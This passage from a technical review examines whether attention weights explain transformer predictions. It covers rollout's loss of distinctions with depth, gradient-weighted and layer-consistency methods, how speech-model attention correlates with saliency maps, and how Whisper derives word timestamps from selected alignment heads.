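Even the best scores are low compared with the AP of 51.8 for DETR's own boxes. Chefer and colleagues left out small objects and counted a mask as correct if it overlapped with the true outline by at least 20%, instead of the usual 50%. With a stricter threshold, the other methods did only slightly better than chance.

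The test measures plausibility, like the alignment error rate, since a detector may recognise a cat by its ears or a boat by the water around it. The paper tests faithfulness with deletion tests on other models. One of these is LXMERT, which answers questions about images and has a text stream and an image stream that attend to each other. Chefer and colleagues removed image regions step by step for 10,000 questions and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When they removed the most relevant regions first, which should lower accuracy quickly, the area was 51.1 for their method, 54.2 for raw attention and 57.2 for rollout. When they removed the least relevant first, the areas were 63.2, 61.3 and 58.6, in the same order. The methods rank as they did for DETR, but the differences are much smaller. Without the self-attention correction, their method did slightly better in the first test,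 at 50.6.

### Why rollout loses distinctions with depth

Rollout scores 0.1 on DETR, even though it starts from the last layer's cross-attention, which scores 5.6 on its own. A likely cause is that multiplying many attention matrices makes the rows of the product increasingly similar. If all the rows of the encoder's rollout are nearly the same, every object query gets nearly the same map.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyse this effect with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

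$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j \lvert R_{ij} - R_{kj}\rvert.$$

A coefficient of 0 means that all rows are identical, and 1 means that at least two rows have no overlap. In the two-token example above, each layer's matrix (with the residual term) has a coefficient of 0.4, and the rollout has a coefficient of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With more tokens, the product of the layers' coefficients is only an upper limit, and the rollout's actual coefficient is usually much lower.

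Biccari and colleagues found that the coefficient fell with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. Rollout's ranking of the input variables agreed with that of a gradient-based attribution method for some of the top variables, but only weakly overall. They say rollout is a diagnostic of how attention spreads information, not a faithful attribution.

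A near-zero coefficient doesn't mean that the model has lost the distinctions. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed the rollout of DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image encoder, averaged it over 512 images, and found a coefficient of 0.0022. A value that low would leave every image patch with practically the same content, yet the model's patch features are good enough for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, so the patches remain distinct. Rola concludes that they must be kept distinct by the parts of the model that rollout leaves out or simplifies: the value vectors, the feed-forward networks, the normalisation and the true strength of the residual connections.

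Both studies used models without cross-attention, so they are only indirect evidence about what happened in DETR. They fit another result from Chefer and colleagues, in which rollout beat raw attention in both deletion tests on a vision transformer that classifies whole images. Rollout scored 53.1 against 45.6 when the least relevant patches were removed first, where higher is better, and 20.1 against 24.0 when the most relevant were removed first, where lower is better. Such a classifier needs only the matrix row for the token it classifies from, so it matters less if the other rows look the same. A detector or a translation model needs a different row for each output.

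### What the gradient adds to attention

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether an input supports a prediction or counts against it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how often this matters. They removed the input with the largest weight and counted a violation if the model became more confident in its answer. On a visual question-answering dataset, raw attention had a violation rate of 40%. Multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced it to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave a rate of 27%, and using only its size gave 25%, so both contribute.

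Chefer and colleagues' method generally did best among the attention-based methods for transformers that Liu and colleagues tested, which included rollout. But Liu and colleagues tested them on classifiers and question-answering models, not encoder-decoders. Chefer and colleagues' method also drops negative values, so its map can show what supported "castle" but not what counted against it.

The success of gradient weighting is weak evidence about attention weights themselves. The derivative of an output score with respect to a weight depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies, on all the later layers (including their feed-forward networks) and on the final scoring step. Much of the combined map's faithfulness may come from these rather than from the attention weights. Gradient weighting also requires a backward pass through the model for every output token, while plain attention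 weights are available as soon as the model has run.

### Scoring consistency across layers

Some recent methods go back to attention weights alone and look for inputs that score highly in many layers. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, call theirs MACS. For each input token i, it takes the largest weight $m_i^{(l)}$ that any head in layer l gives the token, and multiplies across layers:

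$$C_i = \prod_{l}\left(\alpha\, m_i^{(l)} + 1 - \alpha\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.8.$$

The added 0.2 keeps a near-zero weight in one layer from bringing the whole score close to zero. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.4 in each of three layers and another has weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Both average 0.4, but MACS gives the first token 0.52³ = 0.14 and the second 0.92 × 0.36 × 0.28 = 0.09.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1-8B, a decoder-only model with no cross-attention, using 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. They scored how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the text. MACS scored 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for AttnLRP (a propagation method), 0.32 for AtMan and 0.15 for rollout, which barely beat random scores at 0.11. These figures use the generation step that gave the best result for each question, which can't be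 identified without knowing the answer. In a deletion test that didn't select the best step, MACS and AttnLRP were about equal and did much better than rollout. Replacing the largest weight across heads with the mean lowered MACS's score only from 0.60 to 0.57. They didn't compare MACS with a plain mean over layers, so the benefit of multiplying across layers is uncertain.

Rewarding consistency across layers may be a mistake for translation. In the earlier example, the early layer follows the word just read, while the late layer, which uses Marian's weights, follows the word to come. At the step that predicts *weiß*, the early layer gives "now" 0.92 and "knows" 0.04, while the late layer gives them 0.01 and 0.85. MACS would score them 0.19 and 0.20, almost as close a tie as the plain average. An end marker that attracts high weights in every layer would score higher than both. Lan and colleagues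 excluded special tokens from their evaluation, and anyone using MACS on a translation model would need to do the same.

Detectors are a better fit, since an object query should represent much the same object in each layer. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) explain DETR-like models by fusing cross-attention maps from several decoder layers, without gradients. They select the query that best matches a detected object in the last layer, follow it through the other layers, and weight each layer's map. One branch of the fusion uses an arithmetic mean, which keeps regions that only some layers attend to, and the other uses a geometric mean, which favours regions on which the layers agree. If two equally weighted layers have attention values of 0.8 and 0.1 for a region, the arithmetic mean is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.28.

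On three image datasets, Xiang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of leading gradient and perturbation methods, with much less computation. Averaging over layers therefore looks more promising for detectors than it did in Chefer and colleagues' comparison, where the raw-attention baseline used only the last layer.

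## Speech recognition and translation: attention compared with saliency maps

Most of the studies so far either scored attention against human alignments or compared a single layer with an attribution method. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with saliency maps for every decoder layer of three speech models and every head of one of them. It is therefore the most direct test of which layers and averages track the input that a prediction depended on. Its evidence for the title's claim that attention is "half" an explanation is much weaker than its evidence on how the layers compare.

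Developers already use cross-attention in speech models to estimate when each word was spoken and to decide when a live translation system has received enough audio to continue. Saliency maps could serve some of the same purposes but take far longer to compute. On one GPU, the smallest model took about 2.5 minutes to transcribe the test set and produce its attention weights, but about 27 hours to produce the saliency maps. The largest model took six to eight days to produce the maps, depending on the language.

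### The models and the saliency maps

The input to these models is a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers shorten it by a factor of four, so each encoder output represents 40 milliseconds of audio. The encoder is a Conformer, which combines self-attention with convolutions, and the decoder is an ordinary transformer decoder.

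| Model | Parameters | Decoder layers | Heads per layer | Training speech | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 125 million | 6 | 8 | 3,000 hours of English | Transcription |
| Small | 474 million | 6 | 16 | Over 150,000 hours of English and Italian | Transcription and translation |
| Large | 878 million | 12 | 16 | The same | The same |

The saliency maps come from a perturbation method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SPES*. It works in four steps:

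1. Divide the spectrogram into patches by grouping neighbouring cells with similar energy. The method does this at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio for recordings of up to 7.5 seconds.
2. Blank out each patch with a probability of one half, and repeat this 20,000 times with different random choices.
3. After each round, measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, including those the model did not choose.
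4. Score each cell by the average divergence over the rounds in which it was blank.

If $r_n$ is the divergence in round n, and $M_n$ is 0 where that round blanked the spectrogram and 1 elsewhere, the score for time t and frequency f is

$$s_{tf} = \frac{\sum_n r_n\,(1 - M_n[t,f])}{\sum_n (1 - M_n[t,f])}.$$

Suppose four rounds give divergences of 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and 0.3. A cell that was blank in rounds 1 and 2 scores 1.9, and one that was blank in rounds 2 and 4 scores 1.05. The second cell's score may be due entirely to other patches that were blank in round 2. This is why the method needs thousands of rounds.

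A saliency map covers both time and frequency, but attention covers only time, so for each encoder output Papi and colleagues kept only the highest saliency value across the 80 frequency bands and the four corresponding time steps. They then standardised both matrices by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They standardised attention separately for each audio frame, so that a frame with a high weight for every token, such as an attention sink, no longer stands out. They standardised saliency separately for each output token, because some tokens' probabilities change more than others in response to any disturbance.

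Finally, they computed the Pearson correlation. With $a_k$ and $s_k$ for the attention and saliency values of the k-th pair of output token and audio frame, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)(s_k - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two sets of values rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Abnar and Zuidema used rank correlations for rollout, which depend only on the order of the values. Papi and colleagues chose Pearson because most frames are irrelevant to any given token, so many scores are near zero and their order is arbitrary.

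The attention weights were recorded while the model generated its own transcripts and translations. This avoids a problem in the translation studies, where the decoder had to follow a reference translation that it might not have generated on its own.

### Layers and heads in the base model

These are the correlations with input saliency for English transcription. The last row averages the eight heads of a layer before computing the correlation, and the last column averages across the six layers in the same way:

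| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.076 | 0.013 | 0.455 | 0.452 | 0.508 | 0.377 | 0.546 |
| Head 2 | −0.021 | 0.122 | 0.404 | 0.344 | 0.463 | 0.394 | 0.456 |
| Head 3 | 0.096 | 0.039 | 0.348 | 0.227 | 0.466 | 0.508 | 0.455 |
| Head 4 | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.386 | 0.405 | 0.521 | 0.386 | 0.574 |
| Head 5 | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.263 | 0.314 | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
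| Head 6 | 0.053 | 0.089 | 0.136 | 0.512 | 0.374 | 0.371 | 0.541 |
| Head 7 | −0.020 | 0.119 | 0.248 | 0.414 | 0.502 | 0.424 | 0.525 |
| Head 8 | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.246 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.322 | 0.500 |
| Heads averaged | 0.111 | 0.178 | 0.443 | 0.546 | 0.578 | 0.588 | 0.577 |

The last layer matches the saliency maps best, but it scores only 0.010 higher than layer 5, and averaging all six layers does about as well as either. Averaging heads makes a larger difference. The best of the 48 heads scores 0.521, and the head averages for layers 4, 5 and 6 are all higher. Papi and colleagues write that averaging heads "consistently outperforms selecting individual heads". This is true in five of the six layers, but in layer 3, head 1 alone scores 0.455 and the average scores 0.443.

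The very low scores for layers 1 and 2 have at least two possible explanations. These layers may attend to nothing in particular, or they may track the word just written rather than the next one, as the early layers of translation models do. Neighbouring words in a transcript come from neighbouring stretches of audio, so a layer one word behind would attend to the wrong stretch at almost every step. Comparing each row of attention with the saliency map of the previous token would distinguish the two.

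Heads with the same number in different layers have no particular relation to each other, so each head's entry in the last column is in effect the average of six arbitrary heads, one from each layer. The entry for head 4 is 0.574, almost as high as the entry for the average of all 48 heads. Heads in different layers seem to make rather different errors, so averaging a few of them is enough to cancel most of those errors.

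### Why averaging heads helps

A simple formula explains how eight heads that score about 0.41 each can reach 0.588 together. Suppose that k heads have equal variance, that each has a correlation of r with the saliency map, and that each pair of heads has a correlation of c. Averaging the heads doesn't change their covariance with the map, but it reduces the variance to (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of what one head has. The average therefore has a correlation of

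$$\rho_{\text{mean}} = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

If the heads are identical, c is 1 and averaging gains nothing. The lower c is, the more of their errors cancel.

In layer 6, the mean of the eight single-head correlations is 0.412. For the average to reach 0.588, c has to be about 0.42. The same calculation for the other layers with substantial correlations gives:

| | Mean of single heads (r) | Heads averaged | Implied correlation between heads (c) |
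|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.311 | 0.443 | 0.42 |
| Layer 4 | 0.395 | 0.546 | 0.46 |
| Layer 5 | 0.480 | 0.578 | 0.64 |
| Layer 6 | 0.412 | 0.588 | 0.42 |

This is only an illustration. Real heads don't have equal variances, and a head with sharp peaks counts for more in an average of raw weights than one with nearly even weights. The published figures are also averages over many recordings. But the estimates suggest a reason the last two layers have close results: layer 5 has the better heads, but they resemble each other more, so averaging helps them less. Anyone limited to a single head would do better to take it from layer 5.

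The formula also implies that the correlation can't exceed $r/\sqrt{c}$, or about 0.64 for layer 6, however many heads of this kind we average. Doubling the number of heads to 16 would raise it only from 0.588 to about 0.61.

When the items differ in quality, as layers do, the formula becomes

$$\rho_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{k + 2\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}}}.$$

Each added layer increases the numerator by its own correlation with the saliency map, and increases the sum under the square root by at least 1 unless it is negatively correlated with the layers already there. A weak layer adds little to the numerator, so it can lower the result. For example, if two good layers each have a correlation of 0.58 with the saliency map and 0.8 with each other, their average scores 1.16/√3.6 = 0.61. Adding a layer that scores 0.11 and is uncorrelated with the others lowers this to 1.27/√4.6 = 0.59.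 A second such layer lowers it to 1.38/√5.6 = 0.58, which is no better than one good layer alone. An uncorrelated layer would need to score at least 0.15 to be worth adding to the two good layers.

Something similar probably happens in the base model, where the average of all six layers (0.577) scores slightly lower than layer 6 alone (0.588). Papi and colleagues suggest that indiscriminate averaging dilutes the signal. They did not test an average of layers 4 to 6, or of the best few heads from any layer, and either might well have scored higher than every entry in their table.

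### The larger models

In the large model, the best single layer is between layer 8 and layer 10 of 12:

| Task | Best single layer | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | All 12 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 0.611 (layer 9) | 0.551 | 0.561 | 0.621 |
| Italian transcription | 0.518 (layer 10) | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.544 |
| English-to-Italian translation | 0.529 (layers 9 and 10) | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.551 |
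| Italian-to-English translation | 0.467 (layer 8) | 0.430 | 0.431 | 0.492 |

The rule from Garg and colleagues' translation models is to use the second-to-last layer, which would be a mistake in the 12-layer model. Layer 11 is slightly worse than layer 12 for every task and clearly worse than the layers just below it. The rule works better in the small model, which has six layers. Layer 5 is the best for both translation tasks, and for English transcription layers 4 and 5 both score 0.639, compared with 0.614 for the last layer. A layer about three-quarters of the way up would have been a reasonable choice in both models.

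Averaging all the layers gives scores close to those of the best layer. In the large model, averaging raises the scores by 0.010 to 0.026. In the small model, the score for English transcription drops from 0.639 to 0.633, and the scores for both translation tasks change by 0.003 or less. The main advantage of averaging is that it doesn't require saliency maps to find the best layer. In the large model, the average scores 0.035 to 0.062 higher than the last layer.

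This seems to conflict with the results on word alignment, where averaging all the layers did much worse than picking a good one. This may be partly because alignment error rate depends only on the highest weight in each row, so a wrong word that wins narrowly counts as a complete error, while a correlation falls gradually. In the earlier invented example, averaging six layers gave the correct source word A a weight of 0.38, its rival B 0.50, and all the other words a total of 0.12. If seven other words share the 0.12 equally, this row has a correlation of 0.53 with a saliency map that puts everything on A. That correlation is typical of this study, but an alignment test would count the row as an error.

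All the models scored higher on English transcription than on any other task. Papi and colleagues attribute the lower translation scores to the difficulty of the task and the lower Italian scores to the training data, which was 84% English. The larger models also made about twice as many errors transcribing Italian as English. But transcripts follow the order of the speech, so the attention and saliency matrices both have a diagonal band from the first word to the last, which translation breaks up. Two such bands will correlate even if the matrices agree on little else. Scoring the saliency maps against a plain band that marks only when each word was spoken would show how much of the correlation comes from the diagonal.

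### Saliency on the encoder outputs

As in translation models, context mixing may explain part of the mismatch between attention and input saliency. Attention could accurately show which encoder outputs the decoder uses and still be a poor match for which parts of the audio matter.

To test this, Papi and colleagues computed a second set of saliency maps. Instead of blanking patches of the spectrogram, they set whole encoder outputs to zero, each with a probability of 0.7, again 20,000 times. These are the correlations of both kinds of map with attention averaged over all layers and heads:

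| Task | Model | Input saliency | Encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | Base | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | Small | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English transcription | Large | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian transcription | Small | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian transcription | Large | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| English-to-Italian translation | Small | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English-to-Italian translation | Large | 0.551 | 0.683 |
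| Italian-to-English translation | Small | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian-to-English translation | Large | 0.492 | 0.633 |

Attention matches the encoder outputs better in all nine cases, by 0.03 to 0.18, as we would expect if context mixing were part of the problem.

The large model's averages over layers for Italian-to-English translation and Italian transcription appear to have been swapped. For translation, the average (0.633) is 0.08 above the best single layer (0.553), a much bigger gain than anywhere else. For transcription, the average (0.573) is well below the best layer (0.619). Swapping the averages would give gains of 0.020 and 0.014, in line with the other tasks. The conclusion about context mixing would hold either way.

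The size of the difference is at best a rough measure of context mixing, because the two sets of maps also differ in how they were made. The first set comes from blanking irregular patches and reducing a grid to a single line, and the second from deleting whole vectors, which needed no reduction. Deleting vectors is closer to how attention works, so it might have given higher correlations even if the encoder did no context mixing.

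The last layer is never the best match for the saliency maps for the encoder outputs. In the base model, layer 5 scores 0.745 and layer 6 scores 0.693, whereas layer 6 scores higher against the saliency maps for the input. In the small model, layer 4 is best for three of the four tasks and layer 5 is best for Italian transcription. In the large model, layer 10 is best for three tasks and layer 8 for the other. Layer 6's narrow win in the first table is therefore an exception and a weak reason to prefer the last layer.

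A substantial mismatch remains even where the encoder is not involved. Some of it must come from the other limits of attention weights, which don't account for the length of the value vectors or for what later layers do with the retrieved information.

### Removing the frames that matter most

A correlation shows only that two maps are similar. To test the explanations against the base model's behaviour, Papi and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5% and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct transcript. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to the average error rate across the steps. A good explanation ranks the crucial parts highest, so the error rate rises quickly and the score is high.

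Attention scored 41.2, saliency reduced to the time axis 52.9, and the full saliency map 91.3.

The gap between 41.2 and 91.3 exaggerates how weak attention is as a guide to timing. The full saliency map can remove individual cells anywhere in the recording, such as the frequency bands that carry a vowel, whereas attention can only remove whole slices of time. Removing the saliency map's frequency axis accounts for 38.4 points of the gap. The remaining 11.7 points are the fair comparison, and saliency still does better.

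The deletion test also ranks the parts of the spectrogram once for the whole sentence, after combining the maps of all its tokens, whereas the correlations compare the maps token by token. A map could therefore score well on the deletion test by separating speech from silence, even if it assigned every sound to the wrong word. The correlations would reveal that error. Without a score for removing frames in random order, it is also hard to tell how much of the 41.2 is due to attention.

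*Listening with Attention* by Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) reports better results for attention. In a deletion test on OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, where lower scores are better, raw cross-attention scored 0.58, ahead of integrated gradients (0.65) and two widely used perturbation methods, SHAP (0.68) and LIME (0.72). Methods that combined attention with gradients or rollout did better still, and the one that Ranjan and colleagues propose scored 0.45. They rescaled all the scores and estimate that these vary by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs, so the smaller gaps mean little. They also describe the attention baseline as the last layer "or averaged", so it is unclear which layers they used. Still, the result suggests that attention's rank depends a good deal on which attribution methods it is compared with.

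### A correlation of 0.5 is not half of the relevance

The "half" in the paper's title comes from reading correlations as percentages. The paper describes correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 with input saliency as "49-63% of the total input relevance", and correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with encoder-output saliency as 52–75%. This claim appears in both the long and short versions.

The square of a correlation coefficient, not the coefficient itself, gives the proportion of the variance in one set of values that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. By this measure, correlations of 0.49 and 0.63 mean that attention accounts for 24% to 40% of the variance in input saliency. For the encoder outputs, the range is 27% to 57%.

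But variance in a standardised saliency map is not the same as relevance either. If a recording has ten frames, the three that make up one word are equally relevant to a prediction, and attention puts all its weight on one of those three, the correlation is 0.51. All the weight is on the right word, and we could say attention captured all, a third or 26% of the relevance, depending on the definition. In the example of A and B above, attention gave more weight to the wrong word and the correlation was 0.53. We therefore can't tell from a score near 0.5 whether attention always picks the right place or never does.

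Claiming a share would require defining it directly. One option is to take the frames with the highest attention, up to a fixed proportion of the recording, and calculate the percentage of total saliency that falls on them. Another is to measure how often the most-attended frame lies within the most salient word. Both would give percentages that are easy to interpret, and both could be computed from the existing maps.

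The problem with "half" doesn't affect the ranking of layers and averages, because a higher correlation still means a closer match when the saliency map and the method stay the same.

### How far the result depends on the reference

The size of the correlations depends on choices that have nothing to do with attention. Before the main experiments, Papi and colleagues compared three ways of reducing the saliency grid to a single line, using the base model and held-out data:

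| Reduction | Correlation, all layers averaged | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over frequency and time | 0.459 | 53.0 |
| Maximum over frequency, then mean over time | 0.565 | 55.2 |
| Maximum over frequency and time | 0.572 | 57.0 |

They chose the last because it had the best deletion score, which is a sound reason. But if they had used the mean, the same attention weights would have appeared to explain 21% of the variance instead of 33%. Speech sounds are concentrated in a few frequency bands, mostly below 2,000 hertz, so a mean over all 80 bands blurs them.

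The maps for the encoder outputs were just as sensitive. When the probability of deleting each output rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the correlation with attention rose from 0.543 to 0.746, and the deletion score from 44.3 to 61.5. At 0.9, both were slightly lower.

In both experiments, the saliency maps with better deletion scores also matched attention better. This suggests that errors in the maps cause part of the remaining mismatch. But the closer match could also arise because taking maximums makes a map more sharply peaked, as attention is.

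Standardising the attention weights frame by frame can make a negligible difference in a silent frame count as much as a clear peak in a frame of speech. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in a frame of speech, and 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001 in a frame of silence. After standardisation, both frames have the values −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. This could lower the correlation, though in other recordings standardisation could raise it by more because it removes attention sinks. Standardising each token's saliency also hides how much the token depended on the audio. Fucci and colleagues found that saliency was scattered over the spectrogram for punctuation marks, the end-of-sentence marker and some predictable words, such as "years" after a number, apparently because the model relied on the text it had already written. In the comparison with attention, these scattered maps count as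 much as the informative ones.

SPES seems to be a good reference, though relying on any single method is risky. In the original tests on English transcription, it had a deletion score of 92.5, compared with 71.4 for blanking individual cells at random and 65.0 for an older method that covers the spectrogram with noise. Its saliency was also significantly higher within the time span of the word being written than outside it. The group that developed SPES is largely the same one that compared it with attention. It calls SPES a "silver" reference because no human could supply the true answer.

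*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* by Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) shows how noisy such references can be. They fine-tuned the same speech model nine times with different random seeds, for tasks such as recognising a speaker or a spoken command. Average accuracy was at least 99%. For each pair of versions, they compared the 20% of the input that an attribution method ranked highest. Chance would give an overlap of 20%, and the typical overlap was below 60% in almost all conditions. Agreement was much higher when they blanked out whole words in the command task, where the answer depends on particular words. They did not test SPES, and some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the nine versions.

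Noise in the reference saliency maps limits the correlation that attention can reach with them. If two independent runs of a saliency method on the same model had a correlation of 0.8, even a perfect explanation would be expected to reach only √0.8, or about 0.89, against either run. With a run-to-run correlation of 0.5, the limit would be 0.71. Repeating SPES with new random patches would measure the run-to-run correlation, but it would not reveal errors that the method makes in every run.

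Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, used the gradient of each token's log-probability to estimate where words begin and end, and compared the results with human-marked boundaries. On spontaneous English speech, the average error for OWLS-1B was 180 milliseconds with gradients and 51 with cross-attention from heads selected for alignment. For Whisper-large-v3, the errors were 53 and 49. Agreement with word boundaries measures only plausibility, since a model can draw on sounds outside the word it is transcribing. Still, if gradients had been the reference for judging attention in OWLS-1B, a low correlation between the two would probably have reflected errors in the gradients more than errors in attention.

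### Training losses that keep the encoder in order

All three of Papi and colleagues' models were trained with two extra losses that may make their attention more informative. These were CTC (connectionist temporal classification) losses, added to the usual loss on the decoder's output, with one applied about two-thirds of the way up the encoder and the other at its end. A CTC loss trains the encoder to output a text without the decoder, predicting a token or a blank at each frame. Because the text has to come out in the order of the frames, this training strongly encourages the encoder to keep information about each word in the right sequence.

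In *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024) trained a speech model with a Conformer encoder and a recurrent decoder 13 times without a CTC loss, using a different random seed each time. In 12 of the 13 runs, the encoder reversed the recording, so that its last outputs represented the first words. The decoder learned to read the outputs backwards and still transcribed the speech, though less accurately. The researchers never observed a reversal in models trained with a CTC loss.

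Early in training, the decoder attended only to the first few encoder outputs, whatever word it was predicting. Later it began to use a frame near the end, and the encoder's self-attention moved information about the first word there. Information about the following words then moved to the neighbouring positions one by one, in reverse order. The residual connection, which should preserve each frame's own content, was too weak to prevent this. In the layer where the reversal took place, its vectors were less than half as long as those from self-attention, and the rescaling at the end of the layer left almost nothing of the original order.

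In such a model, attention would track the relevance of the encoder outputs well but would not show which parts of the audio mattered. For the first word, the weights would fall on the last frames of the recording, while an input attribution method would still identify the beginning. Gradients recovered the timing in the reversed models with an average error of 72 milliseconds, compared with 56 milliseconds in a model that kept the order. The correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 may therefore not carry over to Conformer models trained without a CTC loss.

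For translation, the loss at the end of the encoder may have the opposite effect, because it trains the encoder to produce the translation and so could lead it to arrange its information in the order of the target language. In both larger models, English-to-Italian translation does show a bigger gap between the two kinds of saliency than English transcription (0.110 against 0.073 in the small model, 0.132 against 0.097 in the large). The small model's results for Italian speech show the opposite pattern, so the evidence is mixed.

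A CTC loss fixes the order of the words but not their exact timing. Zeyer and colleagues took gradients at several depths of an encoder trained with this loss for live transcription. The word boundaries estimated from these gradients were on average 80 milliseconds too early at the input and 274 milliseconds too late at the encoder's output. Whisper-large-v3 showed no such drift, with boundaries about 10 milliseconds early at both the input and the output. A decoder attached to the live encoder would have to attend to frames more than a quarter of a second after each word.

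## Word timestamps from Whisper: choosing heads instead of averaging them

Whisper is not trained to predict when individual words begin and end, so its accompanying software estimates these times from cross-attention. Subtitling and dubbing need these times, and researchers can check them against labelled recordings. The medium-sized Whisper has 24 decoder layers with 16 heads each, 384 heads in total, and the accuracy of the timestamps depends heavily on which heads are averaged.

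### From attention weights to start and end times

Whisper's encoder outputs are 20 milliseconds apart. As *CrisperWhisper* (2024) explains, the method assumes that the decoder attends most to the audio that is relevant to the current token, so the position of that audio gives the token's time. Once the transcript is complete, OpenAI's code runs it through the decoder again and processes the weights in five steps:

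1. Take the cross-attention of a few selected "alignment heads", drop the frames that only pad the recording to 30 seconds, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one.
2. In each head, standardise each frame's weights across the tokens, to limit the effect of attention sinks.
3. Smooth each row with a median filter, which replaces every value with the median of the seven frames around it. A spike in a single frame disappears, while a longer block of high values survives.
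4. Average the heads.
5. Find the best path through the resulting matrix with dynamic time warping.

The path starts at the first token and first frame and ends at the last token and last frame. Each move goes to the next frame, the next token or both, and never backwards. If $s_{ij}$ is the averaged score for token i and frame j, the best total on reaching that cell is

$$D_{ij} = s_{ij} + \max(D_{i-1,j-1},\ D_{i-1,j},\ D_{i,j-1}).$$

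Here is an invented example, with stretches of 100 milliseconds instead of single frames:

| | 0–100 ms | 100–200 ms | 200–300 ms | 300–400 ms | 400–500 ms | 500–600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| had | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| fun | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 |

The path can't return to "had" after moving on to "fun", even though the last stretch, taken alone, would belong to "had". The best path gives each word two stretches and totals 6.3, compared with 5.6 if it reaches "fun" only in the last stretch. "Fun" therefore runs from 400 to 600 milliseconds.

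A word starts when the path enters its first token and ends when the next word starts. Any pause between two words therefore becomes part of one of them, and the code shortens some words with suspiciously long durations near the ends of sentences. The code matches each row of weights to the token about to be predicted, which is the right choice if the selected heads behave like the late layers of translation models.

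Whisper's code contains a fixed list of alignment heads for each version of the model. The base model has 48 heads across six decoder layers, and its list contains eight of them: one in layer 4, three in layer 5 and four in layer 6. *Simul-Whisper* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the heads were selected by hand. An earlier version of the code averaged all the heads in the upper half of the decoder. OpenAI labelled word timestamps experimental in the code change that introduced them, *word-level timestamps in `transcribe()`*.

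### Finding alignment heads without labels

Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, began by using the true word times to find the best single head for each recording. In 72% of recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences with phonetic labels, the best head was one of the same 20. In these heads, each token's attention falls on one short stretch of audio, which moves forward from token to token. Most of the other heads don't show this pattern.

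Their method for finding these heads without labels scores each attention matrix A, with K tokens and T frames, by adding up the lengths of its rows and columns:

$$s(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert A_{k,\cdot}\rVert_2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert A_{\cdot,t}\rVert_2.$$

A row's weights sum to one, so its Euclidean length is 1 if all the weight falls on one frame and $1/\sqrt{T}$ if it is spread evenly over all $T$ frames. The column term favours heads in which different tokens attend to different frames. The method keeps the ten highest-scoring heads for each recording, averages their attention weights and applies dynamic time warping. Like Chen and colleagues' method for choosing a layer, it needs no human alignments, but it can choose different heads for each recording.

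Yeh and colleagues also split Whisper's transcript into characters and feed these through the decoder one by one, ignoring its predictions. "She had your dark suit" then has 22 rows of attention weights, one for each character including spaces, instead of five. Whisper's own tokens are often whole words, so a single row covers a long stretch of audio, and a whole-word token's representation tends to contain more context, which blurs the weights.

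Characters may also make the filter itself work better. Suppose that sentence lasts 110 frames. An ideal head spreads each token's weight evenly over that token's share of the frames, while a head that acts as an attention sink puts every token's weight on the same frame. The ideal head scores $K(1 + \sqrt{K/T})$ and the sink scores $K + \sqrt{K}$:

| | Ideal alignment head | Sink head |
|---|---|---|
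| Five word pieces | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| 22 characters | 31.8 | 26.7 |

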